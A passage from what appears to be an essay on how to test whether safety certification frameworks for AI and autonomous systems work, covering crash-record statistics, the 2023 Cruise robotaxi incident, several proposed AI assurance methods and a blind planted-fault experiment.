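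Near misses and later analyses can also overturn a safety claim, and they are much more common than accidents. When regulators find an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service, they order owners to correct it. A researcher could use these orders, excluding those caused by wear or faulty manufacture, to estimate how often the original approval missed a problem.

Whether certification frameworks have been shown to work depends on which failures count. Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft crash on record has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178, aviation's software standard. The 737 MAX crashes do not count against that record because the software met its requirements, and the requirements were wrong. A framework can keep a perfect record in this way if every accident is attributed to some other part of the process. Anyone validating a framework should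 therefore decide beforehand which kinds of accident will count against it.

### How to read a driverless-car crash record

Driverless cars are the obvious source of a service record, since they use learned components on public roads. But a simple count of accidents can leave out much of what happened, as one crash shows. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) describes an October 2023 crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped after the collision, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it.

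The car had lost track of where the pedestrian was, and its remote assistants could not step in before the manoeuvre ended. Pulling over after a collision was meant to be the safe response. The mine truck relies on a similar assumption, that stopping is safe whenever its monitor detects trouble. Tests of whether the truck stops would not show whether that assumption is true.

Investigators also found deficiencies in how Cruise communicated and reported the incident. The operator of a driverless fleet usually holds the camera recordings and driving logs, so the quality of the public record depends partly on the operator's honesty and care. An assessor who relies on that record should ask whether anyone independent has had access to the raw data.

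Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. If a fleet drove 100 million miles without a death, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its death rate was below 3 per 100 million miles, which is nearly three times the rate of 1.09 for human drivers in RAND's calculation. Less serious crashes are frequent enough to allow a comparison sooner, but a car that seldom has minor crashes could still respond disastrously to a rare event like the one in the Cruise case.

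The choice of comparison group can reverse the result. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on motorways, and drive a third of their miles in cities, so their overall rate is 2. A driverless fleet that works only in cities and has 3 injury crashes per million miles has a rate 50% higher than the overall human rate, but 25% lower than the human rate on city streets. Comparing driving in different conditions can also favour the fleet, for example if the fleet stays parked in fog while the human figures include crashes in all weathers.

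Human drivers leave many minor collisions unreported, while a fleet operator may log every contact. Researchers therefore usually have to estimate the missing human crashes, and their estimate can change whether the fleet or human drivers appear safer.

A crash record can test a company's safety claim only if the company stated the claim before its cars went into service and specified which software version and roads the claim covered. Otherwise the company can pick whichever measure came out best. The comparison should also include companies that have stopped operating, such as Cruise, which left the robotaxi business after the crash. An average over the fleets still on the road would omit it.

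### The evidence behind the AI frameworks

Most proposals for certifying AI are not yet at a stage where accident records could show whether they work. Srivastava (2026) is unusually open about this in *R-BED*, which presents a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, including its tools and permissions. The method estimates expected loss by multiplying the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the average severity of that harm. Each piece of evidence applies to a stated version of the system and has an expiry date.

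Srivastava demonstrates the method on an invented customer-refund system that does well on its tasks but lacks evidence for an important safeguard. He says none of R-BED's components has been empirically validated and lists seven hypotheses for others to test. He also warns that a record can satisfy all his rules even if the system is unsafe.

Surve and colleagues' method, CEDAR-42001, starts with an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. For each item in the audit, it adds which part of the machine is affected, how mature the practice is, and what the company should do next. In an invented fleet of autonomous vehicles, 89.9% of the items conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of those that conformed reached the method's threshold for high assurance. Under other reasonable definitions of the threshold, that figure ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.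 Because Surve and colleagues created both the fleet and the scoring method, the gap doesn't show that the stricter score predicts accidents any better than the audit alone.

They also applied the method to the Cruise crash and found that it captured the problems investigators had documented. That is a weak test, because the assessors already knew what had gone wrong. A stronger test would use only the documents available before the crash, mixed with documents from companies that had no such accident.

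The frameworks and methods for AI can be sorted by the best evidence behind them:

| Evidence | Examples | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Worked illustration | Levy and Perl's two-stage scheme, Pai's miss-rate method, Srivastava's R-BED | Someone can carry out the steps |
| Synthetic data or simulation | Herd and colleagues' CUBICS, Surve and colleagues' CEDAR-42001, Zhao and colleagues' underwater robot | The method gives sensible results when its assumptions hold |
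| Comparison with a known answer | RoMA on six small networks, Dietrich and colleagues' weighted bound in simulation | How large the errors are in the cases tried |
| Service record | None of these | How often approved systems fail in use |

CUBICS is hard to classify because Herd and colleagues also ran it on real driving images. But they did not check whether its estimates predicted the detector's performance on later images, which would have tested the estimates against a known answer.

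TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme comes closest to having a service record, since the company's auditors already use it. But the experience Schweighofer and colleagues describe is of finding faults during audits. To show that its certificates are reliable, the company would have to track the systems it approves and publish how many met their targets.

### A blind test with planted faults

In a year, researchers could learn more from a controlled experiment than they are likely to learn from service records. Suppose an independent laboratory builds sixty braking systems in a simulator. Thirty meet the target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, and the laboratory plants faults in the rest, such as a network that misses people in fog. It then runs each system through a million simulated demands. A system near the target would fail about 1,000 times, enough to measure its true failure rate to within about 6%.

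Several teams would assess each system without knowing which kind it was. Each team would receive what a real assessor gets: the results of 1,000 staged demands, the design documents, and a statement of confidence from engineers who did not know about the planted fault. At least three teams, working separately, should apply each framework so that the laboratory can tell a weakness in the framework from a mistake by one team.

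Some of the results can be calculated in advance. With only 1,000 demands, the plain statistical rule would refuse all sixty systems, so it would approve no dangerous systems but reject every safe one. The cautious Bayesian rule, given engineers who are always 90% confident, would approve any system that completed the test without a failure. It would approve 90% of the systems that fail once in 10,000 demands and 14% of those that fail once in 500.

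Those figures assume that test conditions resemble the conditions in which the system will be used. If the fault appears only in fog and fog is rare at the test site, the Bayesian rule could approve nine in ten of the faulty systems. Nobody can calculate in advance whether people reviewing an assurance case would notice the missing fog tests, or whether people following a development process would have required them, but in that case the experiment would show both.

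If a framework refused all thirty faulty systems among the sixty, the laboratory could say with 95% confidence only that the framework approves fewer than about 10% of systems like them. Lowering that limit below 5% would require the framework to refuse all of 59 faulty systems. The laboratory would also know how often each framework approves safe systems. A regulator could combine the two rates with its own estimate of how many applicants are unsafe to calculate what share of certificates would be wrong.

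The laboratory can plant only faults it has thought of. Faults that developers found late in real systems would make a better sample, if companies agreed to release the files from before the discovery with the names removed. The assessors would also know they were taking part in a test and would probably look harder than usual. The laboratory could reduce this effect by slipping a few of its files into a certification body's ordinary workload, with the managers' consent, and making sure nobody uses the resulting certificates.
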